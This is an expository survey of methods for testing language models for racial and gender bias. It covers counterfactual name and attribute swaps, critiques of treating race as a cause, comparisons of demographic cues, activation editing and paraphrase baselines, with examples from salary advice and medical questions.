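*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's alternative as drawing *constitutive models*, diagrams of the features that make up a social group and give it its meaning. These would give people what they need to argue about which practices are discriminatory, but they would not show a tester whether there is a salary gap or how large it is.

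*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) keeps the counterfactual question but drops the requirement that the category change alone. It uses *backtracking counterfactuals*, which avoid the assumption of modularity. Unlike an intervention, backtracking leaves the causal links intact and involves working out what would have had to be different earlier for a variable to have a new value. In the salary example, that means considering how Jamal's whole history would have gone if he had been White. He might well have had a different job or more experience, so the two prompts would differ in much more than a name. Backtracking is a reasonable way to think about accumulated disadvantage, which an attribute swap can't measure.

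### What perceiving race includes

In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turn from race itself to the perception of race, which many researchers now treat as the cause in an audit. They argue that perceiving someone's race and perceiving the other facts relevant to a decision are often parts of a single act of perception. They also argue that every empirical test of discrimination relies on a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires given that, and that researchers rarely state or defend either. They say explicitly that they are not calling such tests impossible or misguided.

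They explain the point about perception with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist, Ursula, shows people two versions of a scene in which a woman moves her mouth and waves a small stick, and records whether they scream. The woman has a pointy hat and a warty nose in the first version, and a flat hat and no warts in the second. The viewers don't perceive the same behavior in both versions, though Ursula may think she has shown them the same behavior by a witch and by an ordinary woman. They see a witch casting a spell with a wand in the first, and a woman moving a branch and talking to herself in the second.

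Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that the usual notation hides this. They take the example of prosecutors who read a file and decide whether to bring charges. Researchers typically define the effect of perceived race as

$$E\left[\,Y(D=b,\ X=x) - Y(D=w,\ X=x)\,\right]$$

where *Y* is the decision, *D* is the race that the prosecutor perceives (*b* for Black and *w* for White), *X* is the rest of the file, *x* is its content, and *E* is the average over many cases. The comma between *D* and *X* suggests that the prosecutor perceives a race and also, separately, a record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would write

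$$E\left[\,Y(D=b\ \ DX=bx) - Y(D=w\ \ DX=wx)\,\right]$$

Here *DX* is a single variable, not a product. Its value *bx* is the record as a Black person's, and *wx* is the same record as a White person's. They compare this to reading. A reader responds to "effect" as a whole word, and nobody would analyze that response as the effect of "e" interacting with the effect of "ffect".

Suppose the file shows no prior arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest will find this record surprisingly good for a Black arrestee and ordinary for a White one. If the file places the arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location will seem unremarkable for the Black arrestee and odd for the White one. Even when both people have the same record or location, they differ in how unusual that detail seems.

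How often this happens is partly an empirical question, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognize. They cite research by Kunda and Thagard, who found that people are more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person does the pushing. Whether a language model treats "eight years of experience" in a similar way is an open question, but a tester could look for signs by asking the model to guess Greg's and Jamal's previous employers and current pay. If the guesses differed, the model would apparently be inferring different careers from the same words. If they were similar, the worry would be less pressing for this prompt, though the model might still assume different things about the two men when it gives advice.

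### Two aims that can conflict

Many researchers want both to isolate the effect of perceiving race and to measure discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these aims can require opposite decisions about the same fact.

A researcher who compares how courts treat Black and White defendants will usually adjust for criminal record, so that the remaining gap reflects race and not the record. But if perceiving someone as Black includes beliefs about their likely record, a researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of perceiving race should let those beliefs vary. A researcher who wants to measure discrimination may still have a good reason to hold those beliefs fixed, namely that courts owe equal treatment to people with equal records. That might be correct, but it is a moral view, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object when researchers present it as a statistical precaution against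 confounding.

The choice can determine whether a gap counts as evidence of discrimination. In earlier work, Kohler-Hausmann found that prosecutors charged White people arrested for misdemeanors more often than Black people with the same arrest charges and number of prior arrests. On the usual account, this is evidence of discrimination against White people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the same gap is not evidence of discrimination if prosecutors may fairly give less weight to a Black person's prior arrests because discriminatory policing helped to produce them.

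The conflict also affects the salary test. If the model suggests a lower salary to Jamal because it infers that he currently earns less, a tester who wants to measure the full effect of perceived race should count this as part of the effect. A tester who wants to know whether the model gives unfair advice might add the same current salary to both prompts, reasoning that people who earn the same should get the same advice. The two tests could give different results without either being wrong.

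### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard (2025) try to defend the view that race is a cause while accepting that it has social constituents. They treat race as an *abstraction*, a higher-level variable that summarizes many lower-level ones, as "red" summarizes many shades.

Suppose a trainer has taught a bird to peck at red things. At the lower level, every object has an exact shade, such as scarlet, crimson or navy. At the higher level, it is either red or not. An *alignment* assigns each shade to one of the higher-level values, so scarlet and crimson count as red and navy counts as not red. The higher-level description is *causally consistent* with the lower-level one if the effect of an object's color on the pecking depends only on whether it is red, not on its exact shade. Then "painting the object red makes the bird peck" is a precise causal claim,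 even though nobody can paint an object red without using a particular shade.

If the bird pecks at scarlet but ignores crimson, consistency fails. The effect of painting something red then depends on the shade, so the claim about red has no definite truth value until someone specifies it.

For race, the lower level contains facts such as names and universities. Let *C* be the applicant's race, *L* the features of the résumé that make up race for the purposes of the test, *τ* (the Greek letter tau) the alignment, and *Y* the result. With the arrow again marking an intervention, consistency requires

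$$P(Y_{C \leftarrow c} = y) = P(Y_{L \leftarrow \ell} = y) \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ with } \tau(\ell) = c$$

In words, setting the applicant's race to *c* has the same effect as giving the résumé any set of features *ℓ* that the alignment maps to *c*. If the alignment maps "Jamal Jones, Howard University" to Black, changing the applicant's race to Black has the same effect as changing the name and university on the résumé to these.

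This deals with the White man called Jamal who went to Howard. In this model, the name and the university are part of race, so changing race changes them by definition, and a researcher can't hold them fixed. If the alignment leaves out years of experience, they remain a separate variable that the researcher can hold fixed. Modularity applies only to variables at the same level.

The assumption can fail as it did for the bird. Suppose the model suggests $112,000 to Jamal Jones from Howard and $118,000 to Jamal Jones from a mostly White university (again, invented figures), and both count as Black under the alignment. Then the model has no single figure for Black users, so race has no single effect. The tester could divide the category more finely or report an average, but an average depends on how common each kind of résumé is. A tester can easily check for this problem in a language model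 by running every combination of name and university and seeing whether the ones the alignment groups together get the same answer.

People can also reject the alignment itself. An employer might say that a university is a qualification, so the tester should hold it fixed and change only the name. A constructionist might say that a name and a university are far too little to make up a race. The equation can't settle this because it assumes an alignment. A skeptic could conclude that the account only moves the dispute about race into the choice of *τ*. Even so, requiring the tester to write *τ* down is some progress, because others can then criticize it. This is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask of researchers.

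### Which Greg to compare with Jamal

All these accounts leave the tester to decide which facts the two prompts should share. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) uses an example about high school students to show how hard that is. Jamal is a junior with a 3.7 grade average at Pomona High School, which is mostly Black. His White counterpart could be Greg, who goes to the same school and also has a 3.7. But if racial hostility at the school has lowered Jamal's grades, perhaps Greg should have a 3.9, to reflect the average gap between Black and White students there. Or perhaps Greg would have gone to the mostly White school nearby and should have a 3.82, to reflect the national gap.

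Each of these gaps is equally real, so the causal facts don't determine which Greg the researcher should use. The essay suggests that in practice, researchers who find the resulting verdict unjust will choose another Greg, which makes it unclear what the causal reasoning adds. This seems too pessimistic about simple tests, because a tester may have firm views about how a model should treat Greg and Jamal without knowing how it does treat them.

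In the salary prompts, the eight years of experience raise the same problem. A tester who follows Weinberger can keep them the same on the moral assumption that a model may fairly consider experience, which few people would dispute for a salary. Kohler-Hausmann would want the tester to defend that assumption by explaining why users with equal experience should get equal advice even if Jamal had to overcome more to get his. On the abstraction account, the tester keeps the years the same because the alignment doesn't include them in race, and anyone who thinks it should can propose another alignment and run the test again.

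The person who writes the prompts usually makes this decision, and may work for the company that built the model. Suppose the company's tester adds a current salary of $95,000 to both prompts. The model might then suggest the same raise to Greg and Jamal, and the company could report that it found no racial gap. A critic who believes discrimination has held down Jamal's pay might give Greg a current salary of $100,000 instead, and would probably find that the model tells Greg to ask for more. Running the prompts more times would make both results more precise, but it wouldn't show which salary Greg should have had.

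## Choosing the cue: names, dialect, labels and conversation history

Besides using Jamal's name to signal to a model that he is Black, a tester could add a line stating his race, rewrite the question in a dialect that many Black Americans speak, or put some of his earlier conversations before the question. Every cue for race is to some degree a *compound treatment*, an intervention that changes several things at once, so the tester can't attribute its effect to any one of them.

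### What else each cue changes

First names convey more than race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses Black and White first names from three published lists. One list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Mable and Ernestine, which suggest someone elderly, while another includes Jamya and Kaniya, which suggest someone young. The White names include Yitzchok, Stavros and Niamh, which suggest a religion or a family's country of origin.

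Names also suggest social class, which has long worried researchers who run audits on people. Tonneau and colleagues cite Gaddis's *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), on how people perceive the names used in such audits, and Crabtree and colleagues' *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022). Screening for the most recognizably Black names could make the class difference larger if people associate those names with poorer families.

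In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam and colleagues question the validity and ethics of using names as proxies for social groups. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues cite that criticism in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) and had the same problem in their own study. They assigned a name to a group if 90 percent of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records belonged to the group. No names met that standard for non-binary people, so they used names common to both sexes. They called this condition "unisex" because having such a name doesn't make anyone non-binary.

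Using dialect as the cue changes the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate questions from standard American English into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The translations also used nicknames for some cities, so Greg's question about a job in Chicago would mention Chi-Town instead. If the suggested salary then fell, the model might have been responding to race, to region or to informal writing in a question about a professional job. Writing Greg's question in a White dialect wouldn't solve this, because that dialect would suggest its own region or class.

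A label, such as a note in the model's memory that the user is a Black man, makes the category explicit with only a few added words. But people seldom mention their race when they ask about a salary, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

Earlier conversations are a more realistic cue because, as Weeber and colleagues point out, they are part of a model's input whenever a question isn't the first in a session. They are also the hardest cue to match across groups. Tonneau and colleagues took conversations from two datasets. In one, they could compare people who had started from the same opening message, but in the other the topics varied and included credit card debt and whether Coke is better than Pepsi. A model that has just read about a user's debts might give different salary advice for reasons unrelated to race.

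How much this bundling matters depends on the tester's aim. A company that wants to know whether users called Jamal get worse advice can test the name together with everything it suggests, because the name suggests the same things when real users give it. A tester who wants to claim that race caused the gap has to rule out the other things the name suggests.

### The same group under four cues

Most studies use a single cue and treat the result as the model's response to the group. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to test whether other cues would have given the same result. They expanded 501 questions from an existing collection into 14,440. These ask whether a symptom calls for a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else has broken the law. The right answer never depends on the user's race or gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2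 had to answer with yes or no, or with a dollar figure.

Each question appeared without a cue and with each of the four kinds: names, dialect, conversation history and labels. The researchers then calculated how much each cue moved the answer to each question:

$$d_{k,g}(i) = \bar{y}_{k,g}(i) - \bar{y}_{0}(i)$$

Here *i* is the question, *k* the cue and *g* the group. The first term on the right is the average answer when cue *k* presents the user as a member of group *g*, and the second is the average answer without a cue. If two cues convey the same thing to the model, they should shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction. The researchers measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of changes rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

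The three lists of names have few names in common but produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of 0.99. The changes were less similar across different kinds of cue. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and labels, about 0.7 between conversation history and the other cues, and about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Overall, the correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group, and about 0.98 between Black and White users presented with the same kind of cue. The pattern of answers therefore depended more on how the tester conveyed race than on which race it was.

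A correlation ignores constant differences, so the models could have treated the two groups unequally despite the figure of 0.98. If a model suggested exactly $6,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would be 1. Some of the shared pattern also has nothing to do with identity, because every name arrives in a memory note and every conversation history adds well over a hundred words, whichever group it signals. Noise may partly explain the low figure for dialect, since each question had only one dialect version but a hundred versions with Black names from each list.

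Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison with seven models, six cues and about 10.5 million answers, and found that answers under different cues were highly correlated overall. A difference in method helps reconcile this with Tonneau and colleagues' result. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes each cue made to the answer given without one.

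Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about a group. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When it had only a name, it answered yes to the man and no to the others, and when it had an earlier conversation, it answered yes to everyone. Only the name cue showed a gender gap on this question. Across the study, explicit cues produced more bias than implicit ones.

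### How often the cue changes the verdict

Tonneau and colleagues compared groups by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. They calculated this ratio separately for each cue in each of the nine combinations of the three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine combinations.

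The researchers then measured how often using only one cue would have led to an unusual verdict. They sorted each result into "favors Black users", "favors White users" or "parity", and took the most common verdict in each cell as the reference. For race, 23 of the 71 single-cue results, or 32.4 percent, differed from the reference. For gender, 22.6 percent did. The researchers describe these as cases in which a single cue would misstate the direction of the gap. That slightly overstates the problem, because the count also includes differences between "parity" and a small gap.

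Most of the gaps were small. Every ratio for race was between 0.920 and 1.077, and the ratios for GPT-5.2's salary advice were between 0.999 and 1.018. If that model suggested $120,000 to Greg, its figure for a Black user would be between about $119,900 and $122,200, depending on the cue. With so many prompts, even a small reversal is statistically clear. The kind of cue changed the figures themselves by much more than these gaps. In a smaller check on GPT-5.2, the average suggested salary ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 across the cue conditions, far more than repeated runs of the same prompts could explain.

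On race, dialect differed from the majority result in six of the nine cells and conversation history in five, while names rarely did. This doesn't show that names are the most reliable cue. The researchers counted each of the three name lists as a separate cue, and the lists gave nearly the same results, so names carried a lot of weight in the majority result. Agreement among most cues also doesn't establish how a model treats a group. If most Black users had long conversations with a model and their names never appeared, conversation history would be the cue to rely on, even if every other cue disagreed.

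### Whether the model infers race from the cue

A cue can test the effect of perceived race only if the model infers race from it. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could usually identify race from job applications, but those applications contained several clues. Tonneau and colleagues asked their three models to classify the user in each prompt as Black, White or unknown, and told them to guess even when the signs were weak. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue in which each model classified the user as Black.

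| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0 | 9.7 |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

When a prompt had no cue, Llama and OLMo nearly always classified the user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". A name test of Llama therefore mostly compares users the model would classify as White with each other. Equal answers could mean that the model treats Black and White users alike, or that it didn't identify any users as Black. The name lists are partly responsible, since one includes Jamal and Tyrone but also Byron, Rodney and Natasha, which many people wouldn't recognize as Black names either.

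Tonneau and colleagues compared versions of the same question to see what best predicted the answer: the race the cue was meant to convey, the race the model inferred, or how difficult the text was to read. They measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs. GPT-5.2's suggested salary was $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, while the difference by cued race was $238. For Llama the figures were $427 and $164, and for OLMo $339 and $150. Inferred race was a statistically significant predictor in seven of the nine cells, and in those cells it had a larger effect than cued race. Reading difficulty was significant in all nine.

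The exceptions are the health and law answers from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. Inferred race predicted no detectable difference in these answers, and cued race was associated with differences of about one percentage point. The pattern is also only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the cues but not the inferences. Names that lead a model to infer that someone is Black may differ from other Black names in what they suggest about class or age.

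OLMo never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its gaps between dialect and standard English were larger than the other two models'. Its salary suggestions were about 8 percent lower for questions in the dialect. Greiner and Rubin hold that an audit changes a perception of race, and on that view this gap is hard to count as an effect of race, because there is no sign that OLMo inferred the user's race. Black users who write in the dialect would still get the lower figures, so a tester studying harm to Black users should include the result. It should be reported separately if the question is whether the model responds to race.

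### Labels and unstated defaults

Since models nearly always register a label, a tester might prefer labels to names. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a problem with them. They studied templates, sentences with a blank for the group, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They filled the blank with terms for six racial groups and had models from several families classify each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. Their measure is

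$$d_M(X) = M(X) - \overline{M}$$

where *M(X)* is a model's error rate on sentences about group *X*, and the second term is the average of that rate over all the groups. Suppose a model wrongly calls 12 percent of the harmless sentences about one group negative, and the average across groups is 8 percent (invented figures). The gap for that group is then 4 percentage points.

Many of the models mislabeled sentences about White people as negative more often than average and as positive less often than average. The pattern was often similar for sentences about African Americans. The results held across three sets of templates, both for models that the researchers had trained to classify sentiment and for models that they only prompted.

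Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this reflects *markedness*, the habit of stating a person's group only when it departs from an assumed default, rather than prejudice against White people. American writers often mention that a president or chief executive is Black, but rarely that one is White. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and models may make more mistakes on unusual text. The researchers found similar patterns for "heterosexual" and for male terms, which writers also usually leave unstated. They present the explanation as a conjecture, since testing it properly would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's group consistently.

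If they are right, a label swap changes more than race, because "Black" and "White" also differ in how often writers choose to include them. This difference could create a gap where there is no bias. It could also hide a bias, if the model is harsher on "Black" because of prejudice and on "White" because the word is unexpected.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO", "a White CEO" and a version with a neutral placeholder. In the salary test, the tester could run Greg's question with no label, with "White" and with "Black". A large change between no label and "White" would suggest the model is reacting to the presence of a label. But the unlabeled version is an imperfect stand-in for a White user, because the model may associate it with a mixture of people.

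### Changing the model's representation of race

A tester who wants to change only the perceived race might try to change it inside the model instead of in the text, which can't be done with an employer. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of those numbers.

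Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this to remove bias from résumé screening. They ran a model on short synthetic texts about Black and White people and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. After some rescaling, this gave a race direction *u* of length one. Whenever the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations *v* along that direction:

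$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u \rangle - b\right)u$$

The term ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The adjustment moves every applicant's activation to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. Adding ordinary details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female applicants. When the researchers edited the activations of four models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

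Karvonen and Marks also used colleges instead of names as the cue. They removed identifying details from résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored the applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, but they treat the edit's success as their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race. The result does show that names and colleges affect the decision partly through something they share. That could still include class, if the direction they extracted from the synthetic texts also captured class.

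Karvonen and Marks neutralized race rather than swapping it. To imitate a swap, a tester could replace *b* with the other group's average, so that the model processed Greg's question with activations that, along that one direction, were typical of a Black user. The prompt would still say "Greg Baker", which avoids the problem of choosing a name. Whether this would count as changing the perception of race depends on what the direction represents.

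Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two versions. They then added multiples of it while the model read applications with White names, to shift the activations toward those for Black names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for Black-named applications in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B, decisions on Black-named applications were more sensitive to the shift than those on White-named ones.

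Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that equal decisions can conceal information about race that could affect them. This is a reasonable concern for a bank, since the researchers also produced a racial gap by rewording the instructions without mentioning race. But the experiment is hard to interpret as a substitute for an attribute swap. Changing the name produces the natural difference, on average, and it left the decisions almost equal. The reversals came from pushes 5 to 40 times as large, which may not correspond to any input the model would ever receive. The researchers also ran a placebo using differences between names associated with the same race. It reversed far fewer decisions, but those differences were much smaller, so the same multiples gave a weaker push.

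*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses models' activations to estimate how much expertise they attribute to a user. The estimates varied with the user's race and gender, but the models' answers largely did not. Socioeconomic status affected both the estimates and the answers, so in the salary test such a model might respond to the class that "Jamal" suggests rather than the race. Telling the models the user's profession reduced the differences in the estimates.

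A model's internal representation of race may also combine several different associations. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three models for individual units that respond to race and ethnicity, and checked which words each unit made more likely. For some units these were names of groups, and for others they were countries, Chinese surnames, words about colonization or offensive stereotypes. In clinical notes, the associated words also differed between direct and indirect cues. They included "African" and "black" when a note stated that a patient was Black, and "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when it only implied this through the patient's language or country of origin. Reversing the units' effects changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

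These findings fit Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that perceiving someone's race is not separate from perceiving other things about them. A direction in a model's activations averages over many associations between race and other traits, and the mathematics does not isolate the part that is race. Editing activations avoids some problems of wording, such as the informality of a dialect or the oddness of a label. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack for commercial systems, and testers who have access must still decide what they have changed.

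### How to audit a cue before using it

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and auditing each one before drawing conclusions about a group. They suggest checking how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the language of the prompt, and what other social attributes it conveys. An audit for the salary test could go as follows.

1. **List the cues the model will see in use.** A salary chatbot may have a stored first name and earlier conversations, but it will rarely have a statement of race. The tester should choose at least two kinds of cue from this list and could add a label for comparison.

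2. **Find out what else the cue conveys.** The tester can ask people to guess the race, age, class and religion of someone with each name, drop the names that don't convey race, and balance the rest on the other traits as far as possible. It also helps to include White names that differ from one another in class. If those names produce a gap of $6,000 among themselves, a similar gap between Greg and Jamal is weak evidence about race.

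3. **Check the edited text.** Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had people judge whether an edited text was fluent, whether it still referred to the group, whether it called for the same classification as the original, and how close it was in meaning. The same questions suit a salary prompt, with "the same correct answer" in place of "the same classification". Native speakers should check any dialect, and the tester should record changes in length and reading difficulty.

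4. **Separate the cue from its packaging.** If the name arrives in a memory note, one version should have a note with no name in it, and another should have no note at all. For labels, the tester needs a version that leaves race unstated. (Harmless rewordings of the question provide a further comparison.)

5. **Ask the model what it infers.** In separate sessions, the tester asks the model to guess the user's race, class and age from each version, without pressing it to choose when it has no idea. If it rarely takes Jamal to be Black, equal salaries say little about how it treats users it does take to be Black.

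6. **Report each cue separately.** The tester should decide in advance which cues will bear on which conclusion, then publish the result for each one and the range across them. If the name produces a gap of $6,000 and the label produces none, the tester can say that the model suggests less to users called Jamal, but not that it suggests less to Black users in general.

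## Comparing the swap with harmless rewording

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Suppose the tester keeps the name Greg and changes only "What salary should I ask for?" to "What salary should I request?" If the suggested figure drops from $120,000 to $114,000 (these numbers are also invented), then an equal drop when the name changes to Jamal is weak evidence about race. The tester first needs to measure how much harmless rewording changes the figure.

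### Gender swaps and paraphrases on medical questions

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared a gender swap with a paraphrase on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, leaving out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant. They made one version of each question by swapping all the gendered words, and another by having a language model paraphrase one sentence, which changed about as much text as the swap did. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1 percent after the paraphrase.

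That is about 137 questions against 130, a gap of seven. If the two sets of changes were independent, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 15 questions in either direction. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.27, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 27 percent of the time even if the swap had no more effect than the paraphrase. A tester who ran only the gender swap could have truthfully reported that changing the patient's gender altered one diagnosis in seven, but this would have suggested a sensitivity to gender that the data don't show.

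The result was different for a larger model, which changed 7.4 percent of its answers (about 68 questions) after the gender swap and 6.0 percent (about 55) after the paraphrase. The p-value for the difference was 0.038, so gender apparently had some effect on this model beyond that of rewording.

For Yang and colleagues, an identity edit is a compound treatment because it always changes the wording too.

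### How the comparison works

The tester first calculates what share of the prompt's *tokens* (words or pieces of words) the swap changes, then has a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share. In one case, a patient described "a somewhat intense ache" in the arms after sneezing. Swapping the patient's gender changed one of the prompt's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

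The size of the rewording matters because bigger edits change more answers. When the researchers reworded 5 percent of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about home care in 6 percent of the cases. When they reworded 60 percent, it changed its answer in 14 percent. A one-word swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a rewritten paragraph.

Next, the tester measures how far each edit moved the answers. The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the answer changes:

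$$FR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(p_i) \neq f(p_i')\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *f* is the model's answer, *p* is an original prompt and *p′* is its edited version. The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

The flip rate misses any change that leaves the final answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95 to 85 percent, "yes" is still the likelier answer. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* picks up such shifts by comparing the two sets of probabilities with their average:

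$$JSD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \quad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

*P* gives the probability of each possible answer *k* to the original prompt, and *Q* does the same for the edited prompt. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two prompts have no possible answer in common. If an answer's probability falls from 95 to 85 percent, the divergence is about 0.02.

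For each prompt, the tester then subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the swap, and tests whether the average difference is greater than zero. A study that runs many tests will get some low p-values by luck, so Yang and colleagues divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests in a group. With 12 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.004.

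The divergence has no sign, so it can't show whom a change favors. If the tester expects an effect in a particular direction, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

In their main example, a model classifies the person in a biography as a professor or a nurse. Δ is the model's leaning toward "professor" after the gender swap, minus its leaning after the paraphrase. The direction *d* is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and ε is random variation. The *regression coefficient* β is the average shift toward "professor" from making someone female. A negative β means that this change makes the model less likely, on average, to call the person a professor.

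The leaning is measured in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent, but a probability of 99 percent only to 98.4 percent.

Yang and colleagues checked the method with two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender in 100 medical cases and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87 percent of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. For the negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. Four of their five measures showed no effect beyond that of a paraphrase, and the fifth only just passed the uncorrected significance threshold (p = 0.046).

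The positive control is rather easy to pass, since almost any test would detect a change in 87 percent of answers. Vohra and Ravikiran used a harder one in their audit. They planted disparities of known sizes and checked that the measured gaps followed them.

### Four earlier findings with a baseline added

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave different versions of medical cases to 36 medical students and four language models. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the language more hesitant or colorful. The students and the models decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed tests or other resources. The models' answers were less consistent across versions than the students', and the researchers suggested that the models might be relying on gender and style. They did not compare these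 edits with a harmless paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues reran 100 of the cases on two Llama 3.1 models. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Five tests were significant, and all five involved colorful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect. The models may still be less consistent than medical students, but there is now little reason to think that gender is the cause.

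The second re-analysis concerns Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases in which a doctor must decide whether to prescribe pain relief. In the original study, GPT-2, a 2019 model, was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of eight groups on the same model and found significant differences in five of the 28 pairs. In four of those five, a paraphrase of similar size also had a significant effect.

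This is weaker evidence against racial bias than it may seem, because a race swap and a paraphrase can each have a real effect for different reasons. In three of the five differences, GPT-2 denied treatment to Asian men more often, a pattern that random rewording would not obviously produce. In regressions that compared race swaps with paraphrases directly, the researchers found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to White men. But those regressions didn't test the three GPT-2 differences, which were between Asian men and three other groups: Hispanic men, Black men and Asian women.

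The third benchmark, DiscrimEval, contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, and each prompt states the person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 alternatives that each changed one attribute. None of the 14 had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but some average shifts were large. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 73 percent.

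As Yang and colleagues point out, these tests did not measure the direction of the shifts. A paraphrase that raises half of the answers by one unit and lowers the other half by one unit has an average effect of zero. A race swap that raises every answer by one unit moves each answer just as far, but it consistently favors one group. A test that measures only distance would not distinguish the swap from the paraphrase. The result of 0 out of 14 is therefore compatible with a real preference for Black people in these decisions. A tester could check for such a preference by comparing the average shifts with their signs kept.

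The fourth re-analysis did test for direction, using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in two Qwen3 models, a shift very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the gender swap changed the answer for only about 30 more biographies than the paraphrase did, or 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the total. The models gave one profession such a high probability in most cases that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

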